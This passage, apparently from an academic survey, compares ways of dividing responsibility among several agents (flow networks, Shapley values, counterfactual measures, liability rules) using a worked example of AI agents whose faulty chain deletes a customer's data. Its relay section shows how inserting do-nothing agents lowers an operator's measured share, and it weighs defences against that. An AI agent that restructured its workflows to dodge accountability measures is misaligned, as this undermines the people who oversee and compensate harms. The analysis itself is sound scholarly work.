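Someone who compared the first two columns would join the first mission and skip the second. Joining the first would leave ten people to die needlessly, and skipping the second would lead to a net fifty extra deaths. Using the third column leads to the right choice in both cases.

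Parfit tries to save the idea of shares by adjusting each person's share for how their joining changes other people's shares. In the first case, a fifth rescuer would have a share of 20 but would reduce each of the other four shares from 25 to 20, a total reduction of 20, so the fifth rescuer's corrected share is 0. In the second case, joining raises the others' shares from 0 to 75 in total. Adding the rescuer's own 25 gives 100. But the same is true of each of the four rescuers, so their corrected shares sum to 400 for a hundred lives saved and are no longer shares of a total.

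This problem affects the Shapley value as much as flow measures, since the Shapley shares in the two missions are also 20 and 25. But a measure that is a bad guide to action can still be a good way to assign responsibility afterwards. For example, it would be reasonable to divide a reward equally among the four rescuers in the second mission.

Parfit's alternative also has difficulties with the deletion. When no single act made a difference, he considers the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. This explains why two people who each fire a fatal shot both act wrongly. But in the deletion, the smallest such group is the executor alone, so the retriever, planner and operator would not be among those who together caused the loss. Parfit also acknowledges that there may be no single smallest group. If five people stand on the platform when four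 are enough, any two of them could have prevented the rescue by staying away.

The choice between shares and differences matters less when contributions add up. In another of Parfit's examples, a thousand people each pour a pint of water into a cart that serves a thousand thirsty men. Each contributor adds a thousandth of a pint to every man's drink, or one pint in total, which is also an equal share of the water. Tonnes of carbon dioxide also add up, so the sum-to-total property suits carbon accounts. But the harm from emissions does not add up this way. Heitzig and Hiller point out that warming can push ice sheets past thresholds beyond which melting sustains itself, and they argue that measures of responsibility should reflect this.

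Floridi (2016), in *Faultless responsibility*, gives up the fixed total but still passes responsibility back through a network. He is concerned with good or bad outcomes that arise from interactions which are morally neutral by themselves. By default, every agent that was causally relevant to such an outcome bears full responsibility for it, whatever it intended, although there can be reasons to override the default. Reuther and Schumann, in *Responsibility of Distributed Environments with Human, Artificial and Hybrid Agents*, set out the procedure in five steps:

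1. Identify the outcome.
2. Find the network of agents that caused it.
3. Pass responsibility back so that every agent in the network is, at first, equally and maximally responsible.
4. Correct the outcome.
5. Repeat until the outcome is morally satisfactory.

Floridi's rule is mainly meant for cases where no agent is at fault, and the agents in the deletion were at fault. If we apply it anyway, each of the four bears 100. This makes sense if the aim is to get everyone to improve, because no agent can excuse itself by pointing to another, but it makes no sense as a way to bill them for the loss.

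Floridi takes the idea partly from backpropagation, which trains neural networks by sending information about errors backwards through them. But in backpropagation the correction at each point depends on the strength of its connections, so in this respect the method is closer to the responsibility value.

*Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability* objects that calling responsibility distributed does not show how to distribute it, especially if some parties are more responsible than others or nobody knows all their contributions. Its example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that began posting racist and misogynistic comments in 2016 after interacting with Twitter users. In one analysis, the blame fell mainly on the designers, the developers and those who decided to release it, rather than the users. Floridi's default answers the objection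 by assigning full responsibility to everyone, but an investigator would then have to work out who deserved an exception, which is much the same problem as dividing responsibility.

### Outcomes for which nobody is responsible

Without a fixed total, responsibility can exceed 100 per cent, but it can also disappear. In *Voids or Fragmentation*, Braham and van Hees describe two friends who agreed to meet but forgot to say where. There are two equally likely places, and each friend picks a different one. Neither had an alternative that was less likely to contribute to a failed meeting, so neither satisfies Braham and van Hees's condition for responsibility, and the failed meeting is a responsibility void.

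Justified but mistaken trust can also produce a void. Suppose the retriever, planner and operator were each justifiably certain that the executor would check, while the executor was justifiably certain that the report and instruction were sound. Each agent had good reason to think its own fault could not contribute to a loss. On Braham and van Hees's account nobody is responsible for the deletion, but the flow shares are still 50, 20, 15 and 15. Braham and van Hees had earlier argued that such voids arise in committees only under rather peculiar conditions, but they no longer find this reassuring for other kinds of interaction.

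Responsibility can also be fragmented, with different people responsible for different features of the same outcome. In one example, a committee is choosing between two social choice theorists, Ben and Alice, and an econometrician, Charlie. The vote is tied three ways, and the chair breaks the tie in favour of Ben. The member who voted for Alice is responsible for the appointment of a social choice theorist but not for the appointment of a man. The reverse is true of the member who voted for Charlie. The chair is responsible for both.

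Braham and van Hees prove that a procedure with at least three possible outcomes can rule out both voids and fragmentation only if it has a dictator, someone who can force any outcome no matter what the others do.

The proof concerns people who push for an outcome, meaning that they choose the act most likely to help cause it. Braham and van Hees assume that anyone who pushes for x has also done as much as possible to avoid helping to cause anything else, and so is not responsible if the outcome is not x. Without voids or fragmentation, anyone responsible for one feature of the outcome is responsible for all of them. It also follows that if a group gets its outcome while everyone else pushes for different ones, it could have got that outcome whatever the others did.

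Suppose the smallest group that can force x has more than one member. One member pushes for y, the rest of the group for x, and everyone outside it for z.

- If the outcome is none of these, nobody is responsible for all its features, so nobody is responsible at all. This is a void.
- If the outcome is x, the group did not need the member who pushed for y, so it was not the smallest.
- If the outcome is z, the outsiders can force z, which is impossible because the group can force x.

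The outcome must therefore be y, so one member can force y alone. If the same member pushes for x and everyone else pushes for z, the outcome cannot be z, because the others could then force z while this member can force y. The outcome is x, so this member can also force x alone, and the smallest group has only one member. For every outcome, then, someone can force it alone, and it must be the same person each time, because two people cannot force different outcomes.

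The theorem shows that a void or fragmentation is possible under any procedure without a dictator, not that it is likely. Braham and van Hees would rather accept fragmentation than voids, but acknowledge its costs. In the 2000 US presidential election, they hold Ralph Nader's voters in Florida and New Hampshire responsible for George W. Bush's victory, because voting for Al Gore would have been less likely to contribute to it. Most of those voters were ideologically far from Bush. To avoid responsibility, they would have had to give up voting for the candidate who best represented their values.

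Mohsen and Naumov (2026) show in *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* how to avoid voids by changing who controls which decisions. Much as in the strategic test, they call an agent responsible for a harm if the agent could at some point have guaranteed a different outcome.

Mohsen and Naumov's first example has three lakes and three factories. The first factory must dump its waste in lake A or B, the second in B or C, and the third in A or C. The fish die in any lake that receives two loads. If the first factory chooses A and the second chooses C, the third will kill fish whatever it does. But neither of the first two could have guaranteed that all the fish survived, so nobody is responsible. This responsibility void disappears if one company controls the second and third factories, because it can always keep the three loads apart. Mohsen and Naumov note that other definitions would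 blame the second factory in the original case, because its choice removed the last chance of avoiding harm.

Mohsen and Naumov then define a stronger requirement than the absence of voids. A procedure has peer k-oversight if at least k agents are responsible for every harmful outcome. They prove that if any division of control achieves this, there is one that needs only k agents, and they give an efficient algorithm for finding it. This does not conflict with Braham and van Hees's theorem, because Mohsen and Naumov consider responsibility only for whether the outcome was harmful. Each overseer can prevent the harm without needing the power to bring it about.

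The deletion has one-oversight because the executor can always prevent the loss by checking, and none of the other three agents can guarantee this alone. If one controller ran both the planner and the retriever, the deletion would have two-oversight, because that controller could also prevent the loss by guaranteeing a sound instruction and an accurate report. The flow shares need not reflect this improvement, since the merged agent can still bear the same 35 that the two bore as separate agents.

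A flow measure never produces a void, because it starts by assigning the harm to somebody. If the friends' missed meeting cost them 100, an analyst would have to decide whose direct impact that was. If the analyst attributes 50 to each friend and assumes no influence between them, the measure assigns each 50, but only because the analyst had already decided they were equally responsible. If neither friend's choice counts as having a direct impact, the measure has nothing to distribute.

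It similarly avoids fragmentation by using one network for the whole loss, so each agent bears the same fraction of every part of the loss, even a part it had nothing to do with. Suppose 30 of the 100 units came from losing billing records that only the retriever's report had mentioned. The planner would still bear 4.5 of those units. An analyst could avoid this by drawing a separate network for the billing records, but that would fragment responsibility again, because different agents would be responsible for different parts of the loss.

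## How people judge those who influence others

Experiments on how people assign responsibility can help when the measures disagree, as they do about the monitor that failed to veto the deletion. But the experiments don't establish how people should assign it. A measure that matches ordinary judgements will be easier to defend to those it holds responsible, but it may also reproduce people's mistakes.

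### Votes, gears and advice

In *Responsibility for influencing others*, Hu, Gerstenberg and Wu (2026) compared judgments of people who could influence others, people open to influence, and people who acted independently. They ran three experiments at Stanford, each with 50 US participants, who rated responsibility from 0 to 10.

In the first experiment, five club members voted on a proposal that needed a majority. Some could see another member's vote, and that member either knew this or did not. The second experiment replaced the voters with gears in a toy that worked if at least three of its five gears spun, and some gears could turn others. In the third, mentors advised mentees before everyone voted in private. Participants rated only the people and gears that had contributed to the outcome, and each counted as one vote or one spinning gear.

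| Role | Visible votes | Gears | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could influence others and knew it | 8.34 | – | 8.29 |
| Could influence others without knowing it | 7.90 | 8.43 | – |
| Open to influence | 8.17 | 7.15 | 7.14 |
| Independent | 7.57 | 6.73 | 7.32 |

The influencers scored higher than the independent contributors in every setting, by an estimated 0.75 points for voters who knew that others could see their vote, 1.59 for gears and 0.96 for mentors. Knowing about the influence added 0.44 points in the first experiment.

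The order of the other two roles changed with the setting. Hu and colleagues had expected participants to hold influenced voters least responsible, because these voters seemed to have less control. But some participants thought that seeing another person's vote gave a voter more information and therefore more power. Gears have no information, so this cannot explain the result of the second experiment, where participants may have treated connected gears as a single unit. Mentors tried to shape their mentees' votes, which may have made the mentees' choices seem less their own.

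These explanations may be unnecessary, because the change in order is not a secure finding. In their main analysis, Hu and colleagues allowed for some participants giving higher ratings overall, but assumed that everyone responded to the roles in the same way. When they dropped this assumption, the difference between influenced and independent contributors was no longer credible in any experiment. In the first experiment, only the differences between influencers and independent voters remained credible, so the effect of knowing about one's influence is also uncertain, and only the higher ratings for influencers are secure.

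That result favours measures that pass responsibility to influencers, but the amounts do not fit a flow measure well. If each vote has a direct impact of 1 and a mentee who follows advice passes half of it to the mentor, the mentor bears 1.5, an independent voter 1 and the mentee 0.5, so the mentor gains as much as the mentee loses. Participants instead rated mentors 0.96 points above independent voters and mentees only 0.19 below them. However, they rated each person on a separate slider, and might have answered differently if asked to divide a fixed total.

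Counterfactual measures can also explain why influencers scored higher. Suppose a proposal passes by 4 votes to 1, and a mentee on the winning side would have copied the mentor's vote whatever it was. If the mentor had voted no, the mentee would have too, and the proposal would have failed by 3 to 2, so the mentor has a degree of responsibility of 1. The mentee and the two independent voters on the winning side each have 1/2. This matches the more cautious analysis, in which influencers score higher than the other two roles, which do not clearly differ from each other.

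But the degree of responsibility exaggerates the effect of a larger majority. It falls from 1 to 1/2 for an independent voter when the winning side grows from three votes to four, while ratings in the first experiment fell by only 0.07 points for each extra supporter.

Mentors scored higher when more of their mentees followed them, averaging 7.86 if none did and 8.47 if all did. Gears averaged 7.30 and 9.00 in the same two cases. Both families of measures can account for this pattern. It is harder to explain why mentors whom nobody followed still scored somewhat above the independent voters' average of 7.32. Participants may have been responding to the mentor's position as well as its effects, though the estimate for these mentors is imprecise.

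### Being decisive and seeming critical

Lagnado and Gerstenberg propose that people combine two considerations when they judge a member of a group. One is how close the person came to being decisive, which they measure with the degree of responsibility. The other is criticality, or how much the group seemed to need the person before anyone knew the outcome:

criticality = [P(group succeeds if the person does) − P(group succeeds if the person fails)] / P(group succeeds if the person does)

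If two people must both succeed, each has a criticality of 1. If one success is enough and each thinks the other has an even chance of succeeding, each has a criticality of (1 − 0.5)/1 = 0.5.

They tested this with a fictional game show in which contestants had to click a moving dot enough times to succeed. The rules for combining the contestants' results varied. A weighted sum of the two considerations, with one weight fitted to the data, explained 81 per cent of the variation across 36 average judgements. Neither consideration alone was enough to explain the judgements. When both members of a pair failed, participants blamed a player more if the team had needed both to succeed than if it had needed only one, even though that player's success would have saved the team only in the second case.

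This finding is evidence against using the degree of responsibility alone. Flow measures cannot explain it either, because they track influence passed along a network, and the contestants did not influence one another.

Gerstenberg, Lagnado and Zultan (2023), in *Making a positive difference*, later found that judgements of a person's criticality best fit the credit that person could expect if the group succeeded. People seemed to disregard the cases where the group would fail. If the same is true of harm, people may judge how critical a safety check is by the losses it could prevent rather than by the blame that would follow if it failed.

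An experiment with teams of four gives some support to the Shapley value. Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2013), in *Attributing Responsibility*, describe a challenge that a team won only if C and D both succeeded and at least one of A and B did. When all four failed, each player's degree of responsibility was 1/3, but participants blamed C and D more than A and B. The Shapley shares match that order, with 41.7 per cent each for C and D and 8.3 per cent each for A and B. C's failure alone was enough for the team to lose, while A's mattered only if B also failed. To account for the difference in blame, Zultan and colleagues, who ran the experiment, counted all the ways to make a player decisive, not only the shortest.

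### When the act made no difference

People do not excuse someone merely because the outcome would have been the same without them. In *A Theory of Causal Responsibility Attribution*, Engl (2022) asked 99 participants about two people who each chose an option that could bring about an event. When the event required both choices, 58 per cent called the first person "very" responsible. When either choice was enough, 35 per cent did, and only 6 per cent said "not at all". In that case the but-for test would assign the first person no responsibility, whereas the degree-of-responsibility measure assigns 1/2. Engl paid participants for matching the most common answer, so their answers reflect what they thought others would say.

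Participants blame people for performing poorly even when the result is already certain. In another of Gerstenberg and Lagnado's experiments, three athletes performed in turn and scored up to 10 points each, and their team needed 15 to qualify. If the first two scored fewer than 5 points between them, the team could not qualify whatever the third scored. Participants still blamed the third athlete more for a low score than for a high one.

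A flow measure could reproduce this by treating each missing point as direct impact. But participants also held the third athlete less responsible if the result was already settled, and only when they had learned that later athletes knew the earlier scores. An athlete who knows that the team has lost has less reason to try. Explaining this pattern requires knowing what the athlete knew, and neither the influence matrix nor the equation for the outcome contains that information.

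People can also be punished for a vote that fails. In an experiment by Bartling, Fischbacher and Schudy that Engl reanalyses, three people voted in turn on whether to take an unequal share of some money. The first voter received considerable punishment for supporting the unequal split even when the other two rejected it. A measure that divides responsibility only for what happened would assign this voter none, because the harm did not occur.

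People sometimes give more weight to how a harm came about than to how much difference an act made. Gerstenberg and Lagnado describe a study by Mandel in which one event had already made a person's death almost certain when a second event killed them. Participants rated the second event as the more important cause. This result favours starting from the act that did the harm, as flow measures do, though Halpern and Pearl's definition can also single out that act.

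### What others would have done

Other findings clearly favour counterfactual measures. In another of Engl's scenarios, the first person could bring about an event immediately or leave the decision to a second person. The first person always did so immediately, so the second never acted. 87 per cent of participants called the first person "very" responsible when the second would have avoided the event with 90 per cent probability, but only 41 per cent did when that probability was 10 per cent. A flow measure would give the same result in both cases, because nobody influenced the first person and the second did nothing.

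*If not me, then who?* (Wu and Gerstenberg, 2024) varied how many replacements were available for a person and how likely each was to be free. Participants held someone more responsible when that person would have been harder to replace, in both social and physical settings. Wu and Gerstenberg's model, which simulates what would have happened without the person, explained the ratings better than models based only on what actually happened.

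The presence of others may also affect how responsible people feel for their own choices. Engl reanalyses an experiment by Falk, Neuber and Szech in which members of groups of eight could take extra money, but eight mice would die if any member did. Participants who expected more of the others to take the money were more likely to take it themselves, with a correlation of 0.65. Engl's explanation is that they felt less responsible because they were further from being decisive. But people who already intended to take the money may have assumed that others would too.

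### Passing the decision to someone else

The influencers in Hu and colleagues' study gained responsibility, but people can also reduce their responsibility by letting someone else act. In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) put participants in groups of four to divide 20 points. Player A could choose a fair split of 5 points each, or an unfair one that gave A and B 9 points each and the two recipients 1 each. A could also leave the choice to B. One recipient could then pay a point to take up to seven points from the others.

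| What happened | Points taken from A | Points taken from B |
|---|---|---|
| A chose the unfair split | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| A delegated and B chose the unfair split | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| A delegated to a die, which gave the unfair split | 2.98 | 0.68 |
| A could only be fair or delegate, and B chose the unfair split | 1.53 | 2.85 |

Delegating to B reduced A's average punishment by more than two thirds and was A's most profitable choice. When recipients could punish, 56 per cent of A players delegated, compared with 17 per cent when recipients could not. The pattern did not weaken when participants played ten rounds, so recipients did not learn to punish delegators more.

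A flow measure can account for both this result and the higher ratings for mentors. A mentor bears responsibility for both voting and influencing others, while a delegator only influences and so bears less than someone who makes the choice directly. A and B together lost about the same number of points whether A chose the unfair split (5.02) or B did (5.27). This also seems to fit a fixed total of responsibility, although recipients could take at most seven points altogether, so punishing one player heavily left less for the other.

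The flow measure would match A's share of those points only if B kept about three quarters of the responsibility. It would also need a different rule for the die, which cannot bear responsibility. If A had taken on all of the die's responsibility, delegating to it should not have reduced A's punishment, but the punishment was 4.64 when A chose the unfair split directly and 2.98 when A used the die. In the deletion case, it is unclear whether people would treat a software executor more like a human delegate or a die. They would punish the operator much less if they treated the software like a human delegate.

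Bartling and Fischbacher propose a measure of responsibility based on how much each player's action raised the probability of the unfair split. Suppose a recipient initially puts this probability at 30 per cent, then raises it to 40 per cent when A delegates and to 100 per cent when B chooses the unfair split. A's share of responsibility is then 10/70 and B's is 60/70. The measure explained 42 per cent of the variation in punishment, compared with 21 per cent for a measure based on unequal outcomes and 29 per cent for one based on unkind intentions.

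This supports measures that compare probabilities, but the measure fits A's punishment poorly. When A delegates to B, it assigns A only 2 per cent of the responsibility, based on beliefs the researchers collected from a separate group, yet A received about a quarter of the punishment. Engl also points out that the measure assigns no responsibility to someone who does exactly what everyone expected, even if they could have prevented the outcome.

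Engl's measure combines the degree of responsibility with its expected value when the agent first acts. A delegator who could have chosen the fair split remains partly responsible, but less so if the delegate was likely to be fair. This explains the reduction after delegation without requiring the shares to add up to a fixed total.

People can be punished less for acting through an intermediary, even one with no power over the outcome. Bartling and Fischbacher describe an experiment by Coffman in which a player could deprive a recipient of $10 by taking the money from an intermediary, who then had nothing left to share. Observers punished this less than keeping the money directly, although the intermediary had no choice and the recipient ended up with nothing either way. Engl acknowledges that causal responsibility does not explain this. A measure with a retention rate can reproduce the result,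 but people could then lower their measured responsibility by adding a pointless step.

### What a measure would need

To fit all these results, a measure would need a causal model with probabilities, because people consider who else might have acted and what was likely beforehand. It would also need to represent what each agent knew and assign less responsibility as distance increases. Its shares could not add up to a fixed total, because a mentor can gain responsibility without the mentee losing a similar amount. One could add a third term to Lagnado and Gerstenberg's weighted sum, for responsibility passed on from those an agent influenced. But a measure with so many adjustable weights could fit the existing results without explaining why people give the answers they do.

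A more informative variant of the mentor experiment would tell participants how mentees would have voted without advice, which Hu and colleagues did not do. Suppose a mentee had already decided to vote yes and the mentor then recommended it. Different advice would not have changed the vote, so a counterfactual measure gives the mentor no extra responsibility, whereas a network based on who advised whom still assigns the mentor some. Hu and colleagues also leave open how people judge someone who could have influenced others but chose not to, which is close to the monitor's position in the deletion.

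## Charging agents by their share: incentives and liability

Charging agents for their share of responsibility gives them a reason to reduce it. They can do this by causing less harm or by rearranging the network through which responsibility passes. In the delegation experiments, people escaped most of their punishment by letting somebody else choose. Software makes such rearrangement easy, because adding another agent may take only a few lines of code.

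### A relay between the planner and the executor

Suppose the operator (O) routes the planner's (P) instruction through a relay (Y), a program that forwards every message unchanged. The executor (E) still deletes the data and the customer still loses 100. But the 30 units of responsibility that used to pass from E to P now reach the relay first. At γ = 0.5, the relay keeps 15 and passes on 15. The planner keeps 7.5 of those, and the operator keeps the other 7.5.

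| Agent | Flow, no relay | Flow, with relay | Degree, with relay | Shapley, no relay | Shapley, with relay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executor (E) | 50 | 50 | 1 | 58.3 | 55 |
| Retriever (R) | 20 | 20 | 1/2 | 25 | 30 |
| Planner (P) | 15 | 7.5 | 1/2 | 8.3 | 5 |
| Operator (O) | 15 | 7.5 | 1/2 | 8.3 | 5 |
| Relay (Y) | – | 15 | 1/2 | – | 5 |

The operator has halved its flow share without changing anything it did wrong. Each further relay halves the share again, so three of them would reduce it to 1.9. But the operator's degree of responsibility stays at 1/2, because correcting the retriever's report is still the only other change needed to make the careless goal decisive.

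The Shapley shares also change if the relay is treated as an agent that could have stopped the instruction, as in the last column. The operator's share falls to 5, and the retriever's rises to 30 although the relay has nothing to do with the retriever. If the relay could only copy messages, it had no choice to make and isn't a player in the game, so the original Shapley shares still apply.

The operator gains from this trick only if the relay belongs to someone else or to a company with no money. If the operator must also pay the relay's share, its bill rises from 15 to 22.5.

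An obvious defence is therefore to merge agents under common control and charge their controller the sum of their shares. This deters the operator, but the amount is hard to justify. The operator and relay together bear 22.5 when the relay is between the executor and the planner, but only 15 when it is between the planner and the operator, although the relay does nothing in either place.

Merging also allows a different manipulation. Suppose one company owns both the executor and the planner, which together bear 65 in the original deletion. If an accountant drops the arrow between them as internal and rescales the rest, the company bears only 50, while the retriever's share rises to 28.6 and the operator's to 21.4. To prevent this, a merged agent has to keep its internal arrows as arrows to itself.

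A better defence against pure relays is to remove them from the network and join the arrows on either side, which restores the operator's share of 15. This requires deciding which agents are pure relays, and the natural test is the counterfactual one of whether anything would have gone differently without them. In supply chains, the value-added rule avoids this test, because a firm that resells goods at cost adds no value and so keeps no responsibility. But a message between two programs usually has no price from which to calculate value added.

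### Firms that choose their emissions and suppliers

In *Strategic behaviour under network-based responsibility for greenhouse gas emissions* (2025), Van den Ende models how agents respond to a network-based measure, using the Emissions Responsibility Game. Responsibility for a supplier's emissions passes to its buyers, with a discount for distance. Each agent chooses its emission intensity (emissions per unit of output) and how to divide its purchases among suppliers, trying to minimise a cost that combines its responsibility with its spending on abatement.

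With a fixed network, the game has a unique Nash equilibrium, and van den Ende works out how it changes with abatement costs, baseline emissions and the discount factor. A simplified version shows why a fixed network is easy to analyse. A factory emits 100 tonnes and pays 1 per tonne of responsibility, and cutting *a* tonnes costs it 0.01*a*². If it bore all its own emissions, it would cut 50 tonnes, where the next tonne costs 1 to remove. At γ = 0.5 it bears half of them and cuts only 25. Other firms' emissions may add to its bill, but they don't change what it saves by cutting its own, so its best choice doesn't depend on what they do.

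In this example, charging the factory's buyers for their share of responsibility for its emissions produces no abatement, because the buyers cannot reduce those emissions while the network stays fixed.

Letting buyers change suppliers gives them a way to respond, but makes the game much harder to solve. Responsibility for distant emissions depends on a product of sourcing weights, each chosen by a different firm. A buyer's gain from switching therefore depends on where its possible suppliers buy, and they may be switching too. Van den Ende finds that a closed formula for the equilibrium appears out of reach, but derives a sufficient condition under which moving to a cleaner supplier lowers a buyer's responsibility.

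The condition is needed because a buyer can reduce emissions and still be assigned more responsibility. Suppose a buyer can choose between two suppliers for the same input. The first emits 12 tonnes and uses clean inputs. The second emits nothing but buys from a plant that emits 20 tonnes. At γ = 0.5, the buyer is responsible for 3 tonnes if it chooses the first supplier and 2.5 if it chooses the second, because the plant is a step further away. Switching from the second supplier to the first would reduce emissions by 8 tonnes but raise the buyer's responsibility by 0.5 tonnes.

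For chains without loops, one can rule this out by adding up the emissions within one step of the buyer, then within two steps, and so on. If the new chain's total is never higher than the old one's and is lower at some distance, the buyer's responsibility falls for any γ, because nearer emissions always count for more. The switch in the example fails this test at the first step, where the totals are 12 and 0. As with the operator's relay, a buyer could also keep the first supplier but purchase through a wholesaler, which would cut its responsibility from 3 tonnes to 1.5 without reducing emissions.

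Van den Ende also applies the model to global input–output tables for 1995–2020, examining changes in responsibility, centralisation and emissions reductions. The tables can be used to calculate what each economy would have owed under the measure, but they are weaker evidence of how firms would react to the charge, because firms were not being charged this way at the time.

*Incentives and Emission Responsibility Allocation in Supply Chains* (Gopalakrishnan, Granot and colleagues, 2021) uses the Shapley value instead. It covers firms that jointly produce emissions and pay either a carbon tax or an internal carbon price. A supply chain leader such as Walmart wants its suppliers to cut emissions but may not know what this would cost them. The scheme is footprint-balanced, meaning it has the sum-to-total property.

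A balanced scheme has a problem whenever two firms can reduce the same emissions. Each would make the right effort if it paid for every tonne, but together they would then pay for every tonne twice. If one firm bears 80 per cent and the other 20, and each firm's cost rises as the factory's does above, the second makes only a fifth of the right effort. This is worse if the second firm can cut emissions more cheaply. Under an equal split, neither firm falls short by more than half, which is the best guarantee possible without knowing their costs.

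Gopalakrishnan and colleagues prove that, when firms' abatement costs are private, the Shapley value minimises the largest possible deviation from the socially optimal level of pollution among all footprint-balanced schemes. This guarantee is useful, but it does not achieve the optimum.

### Paying for losses on somebody else's path

*Efficient liability assignment under shock propagation* concerns agents that cannot avoid passing on a loss but can choose where it goes. Gudmundsson and colleagues model a supply chain in which a shock forces the first firm, the source, to cancel one of its contracts. The affected firm must then cancel one of its own, and so on until the disruption reaches an end consumer. Every cancellation causes a loss. They aim to divide the total loss so that the firms, each minimising what it pays, choose the path with the smallest total.

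Charging each firm only for the loss it directly causes its successor can lead to unlimited waste. Suppose the source can cancel either a contract with an end consumer, who would lose 1.01, or a contract with another firm, which would lose 1. Cancelling the second starts a chain of 50 cancellations, each with a loss of 1. The source saves 0.01 by choosing it, but the total loss is 50 instead of 1.01, and a longer chain would increase it further.

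Sharing the total equally among the firms on the chosen path doesn't solve the problem either. If the source can cause a loss of 10 by itself or a loss of 24 along a path with three other firms, it pays 10 for the first and 6 for the second, so it will choose the larger loss.

Gudmundsson and colleagues require a rule to divide exactly the realised loss, with no firm receiving money, and to satisfy four axioms:

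- **Efficient implementation:** whatever the losses, the paths that firms choose in equilibrium are exactly the cheapest ones.
- **Realised-loss dependence:** bills depend only on losses along the path actually taken.
- **Pairwise collusion-proofness:** no firm can change its choice in a way that lowers the combined bill of itself and another firm.
- **Scale invariance:** if every loss doubles, every bill doubles.

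They prove that only fixed-weight rules satisfy all four. Under such a rule, firm i pays a fraction wᵢ of the total loss, whichever path the disruption took. The weights may depend on the network but not on the losses, and any firm with a choice of contracts to cancel must have a positive weight. The theorem assumes that no firm between the source and the consumers lies on every path.

Such rules work because a firm that pays 5 per cent of every loss pays least when the total is smallest. It is harder to show that no other rule works. Suppose two paths both have the smallest possible total loss, and one firm makes the first choice that separates them. If that firm paid less on one path, it would never choose the other, so the other would not be an equilibrium. If another firm paid less on one path, it could offer the first firm a side payment to choose that path. Every firm's bill must therefore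 be the same on both paths.

Realised-loss dependence extends this to paths with different total losses. We can change the losses off the path taken until every path has the same total loss, and the bills for the path taken stay the same. Gudmundsson and colleagues compare paths in this way to show that bills can depend only on the total loss, not on which path was taken or where along it the losses fell. Scale invariance then makes each bill a fixed fraction of that total.

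A firm must therefore help pay for losses on paths that bypassed it, even though none of its choices could have made a difference. In some networks, no rule can charge only the firms on the path.

Suppose the source can cancel a contract with a consumer or with firm A. Firm A can then cancel a contract with a consumer or with firm B. Firm B can only cancel a contract with a consumer. Each of the three paths has a loss of 1.

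On the direct path, the source is the only firm that can be charged, so it pays 1. The source must be indifferent between paths with equal losses, so it also pays 1 on the other two, which leaves nothing for A to pay. Now suppose the loss on A's path to its own consumer falls to 0, so that A should choose that path. Because the loss on the path through B has not changed, realised-loss dependence means A would still pay nothing there, so it has no reason to prefer the path to its own consumer.

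A rule that gives up realised-loss dependence can limit its charges to the firms on the path. The source pays what the cheapest path would have cost, and each firm, including the source, pays for the extra loss its own choice caused. Suppose the cheapest path costs 10, the source's choice raises the lowest possible total to 15, and the next firm's choice raises it to 22. The source pays 15 and the next firm pays 7. This seems much fairer than fixed weights, but it requires knowing what would have happened on paths that nobody took. Gudmundsson and colleagues reject it because losses on those paths are hard to verify and write into a contract.

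The choice is therefore between charging agents who did nothing and relying on a counterfactual model. A payment set by fixed weights is best understood as an insurance premium that also gives good incentives. Calling it a share of responsibility would be misleading, because we can't infer from it what the payer did.

The weights that Gudmundsson and colleagues recommend, which divide each path equally among the agents on it, are also a Shapley value. In the corresponding path-counting game, a group's value is the fraction of all paths whose agents, apart from the end consumer, all belong to the group. When agents join in random order, a path starts to count when the last of these agents joins, and each is equally likely to be last, so they share the path equally. The weights can be computed without listing every path, by counting how many paths of each length go through each agent. This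 takes about a second on an ordinary laptop for a network of 1,000 agents and 10¹⁷ paths.

In a simulated supply chain with 90 firms and 20 end consumers, charging firms only for direct losses would have raised total losses by about 50 per cent compared with the fixed-weight rule. Under fixed weights, 74 of the 90 firms paid less on average, and payments varied much less from one disruption to the next. The firms that paid more tended to be on many paths, such as a central distributor. A distributor with many contracts does better when charged only for direct losses, because it can usually find a contract that is cheap to cancel.

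The theorem has two limits that matter for teams of AI agents. First, it assumes a fixed network, so it gives no protection against relays. Under path-counting weights, a relay would reduce the operator's share of the deletion from 16.7 to 12.5. Second, the model assumes that choices cost nothing. If 90 agents shared every loss equally, each would gain only 1.1 per cent of any loss it prevented, so it would have no incentive to run a check that cost more than that.

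### How courts divide a loss

A legal system has to protect the victim as well as give good incentives, and it can do both by separating what the victim may claim from what the wrongdoers owe one another. Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value*, distinguish three arrangements. Under several liability, each wrongdoer owes the victim only its own share. Under joint liability, each owes the whole loss and has no claim against the others. Under joint and several liability, each owes the whole loss but can recover the others' shares from them, a right called contribution.

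Suppose a court used the Shapley shares for the deletion and the company behind the executor was bankrupt. Under several liability, the customer would recover only 41.7 of the 100. Under joint and several liability, the customer could claim all 100 from the operator, so the wrongdoers would bear the risk that one of them could not pay. The formula for the shares would then affect only how the wrongdoers divide the loss among themselves after the customer has been paid.

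This arrangement can also weaken the relay trick. Suppose the relay belongs to a shell company with no assets and the customer collects 100 from the operator. The operator can recover 50, 20 and 7.5 from the executor, retriever and planner, but nothing from the relay, so it pays 22.5 itself. If the law instead divides the relay's unpaid 15 among the other four in proportion to their shares, the operator pays 8.8 and the trick still works.

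Dehez and Ferey (2013), in *How to share joint liability*, had proposed dividing damages with the Shapley value. Their approach starts from the loss each group of wrongdoers would have caused without the rest. A division is acceptable if every group pays at least that amount and no more than the additional loss its involvement caused.

Their 2016 paper concentrates on injuries that happen in sequence. If the first wrongdoer causes damage d₁, the second adds d₂ and the third adds d₃, the Shapley payments are

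first: d₁ + d₂/2 + d₃/3

second: d₂/2 + d₃/3

third: d₃/3

Liability for each new injury is divided equally among the person who inflicted it and everyone whose earlier wrong led to it. Nobody pays for harm done before they were involved. A court can use unequal weights to reflect how badly each party behaved.

Ferey and Dehez illustrate this with *Webb v Barclays Bank*, a 2001 decision of the Court of Appeal of England and Wales. Mrs Webb, whose leg was vulnerable after childhood polio, fell on a badly maintained forecourt belonging to her employer, Barclays. A hospital trust treated her and negligently advised an amputation. The bank settled her whole claim for £165,953 and sought a contribution from the trust. The court attributed £53,945 of the damage to the fall alone and held the bank solely responsible for that amount. It assigned 25 per cent of the remaining £112,008 to the bank and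 75 per cent to the trust.

| Division of the loss | Bank | Hospital trust | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The court's decision | £81,947 | £84,006 | £165,953 |
| Shapley value with equal weights | £109,949 | £56,004 | £165,953 |
| Each pays for all the damage its wrong led to | £165,953 | £112,008 | £277,961 |

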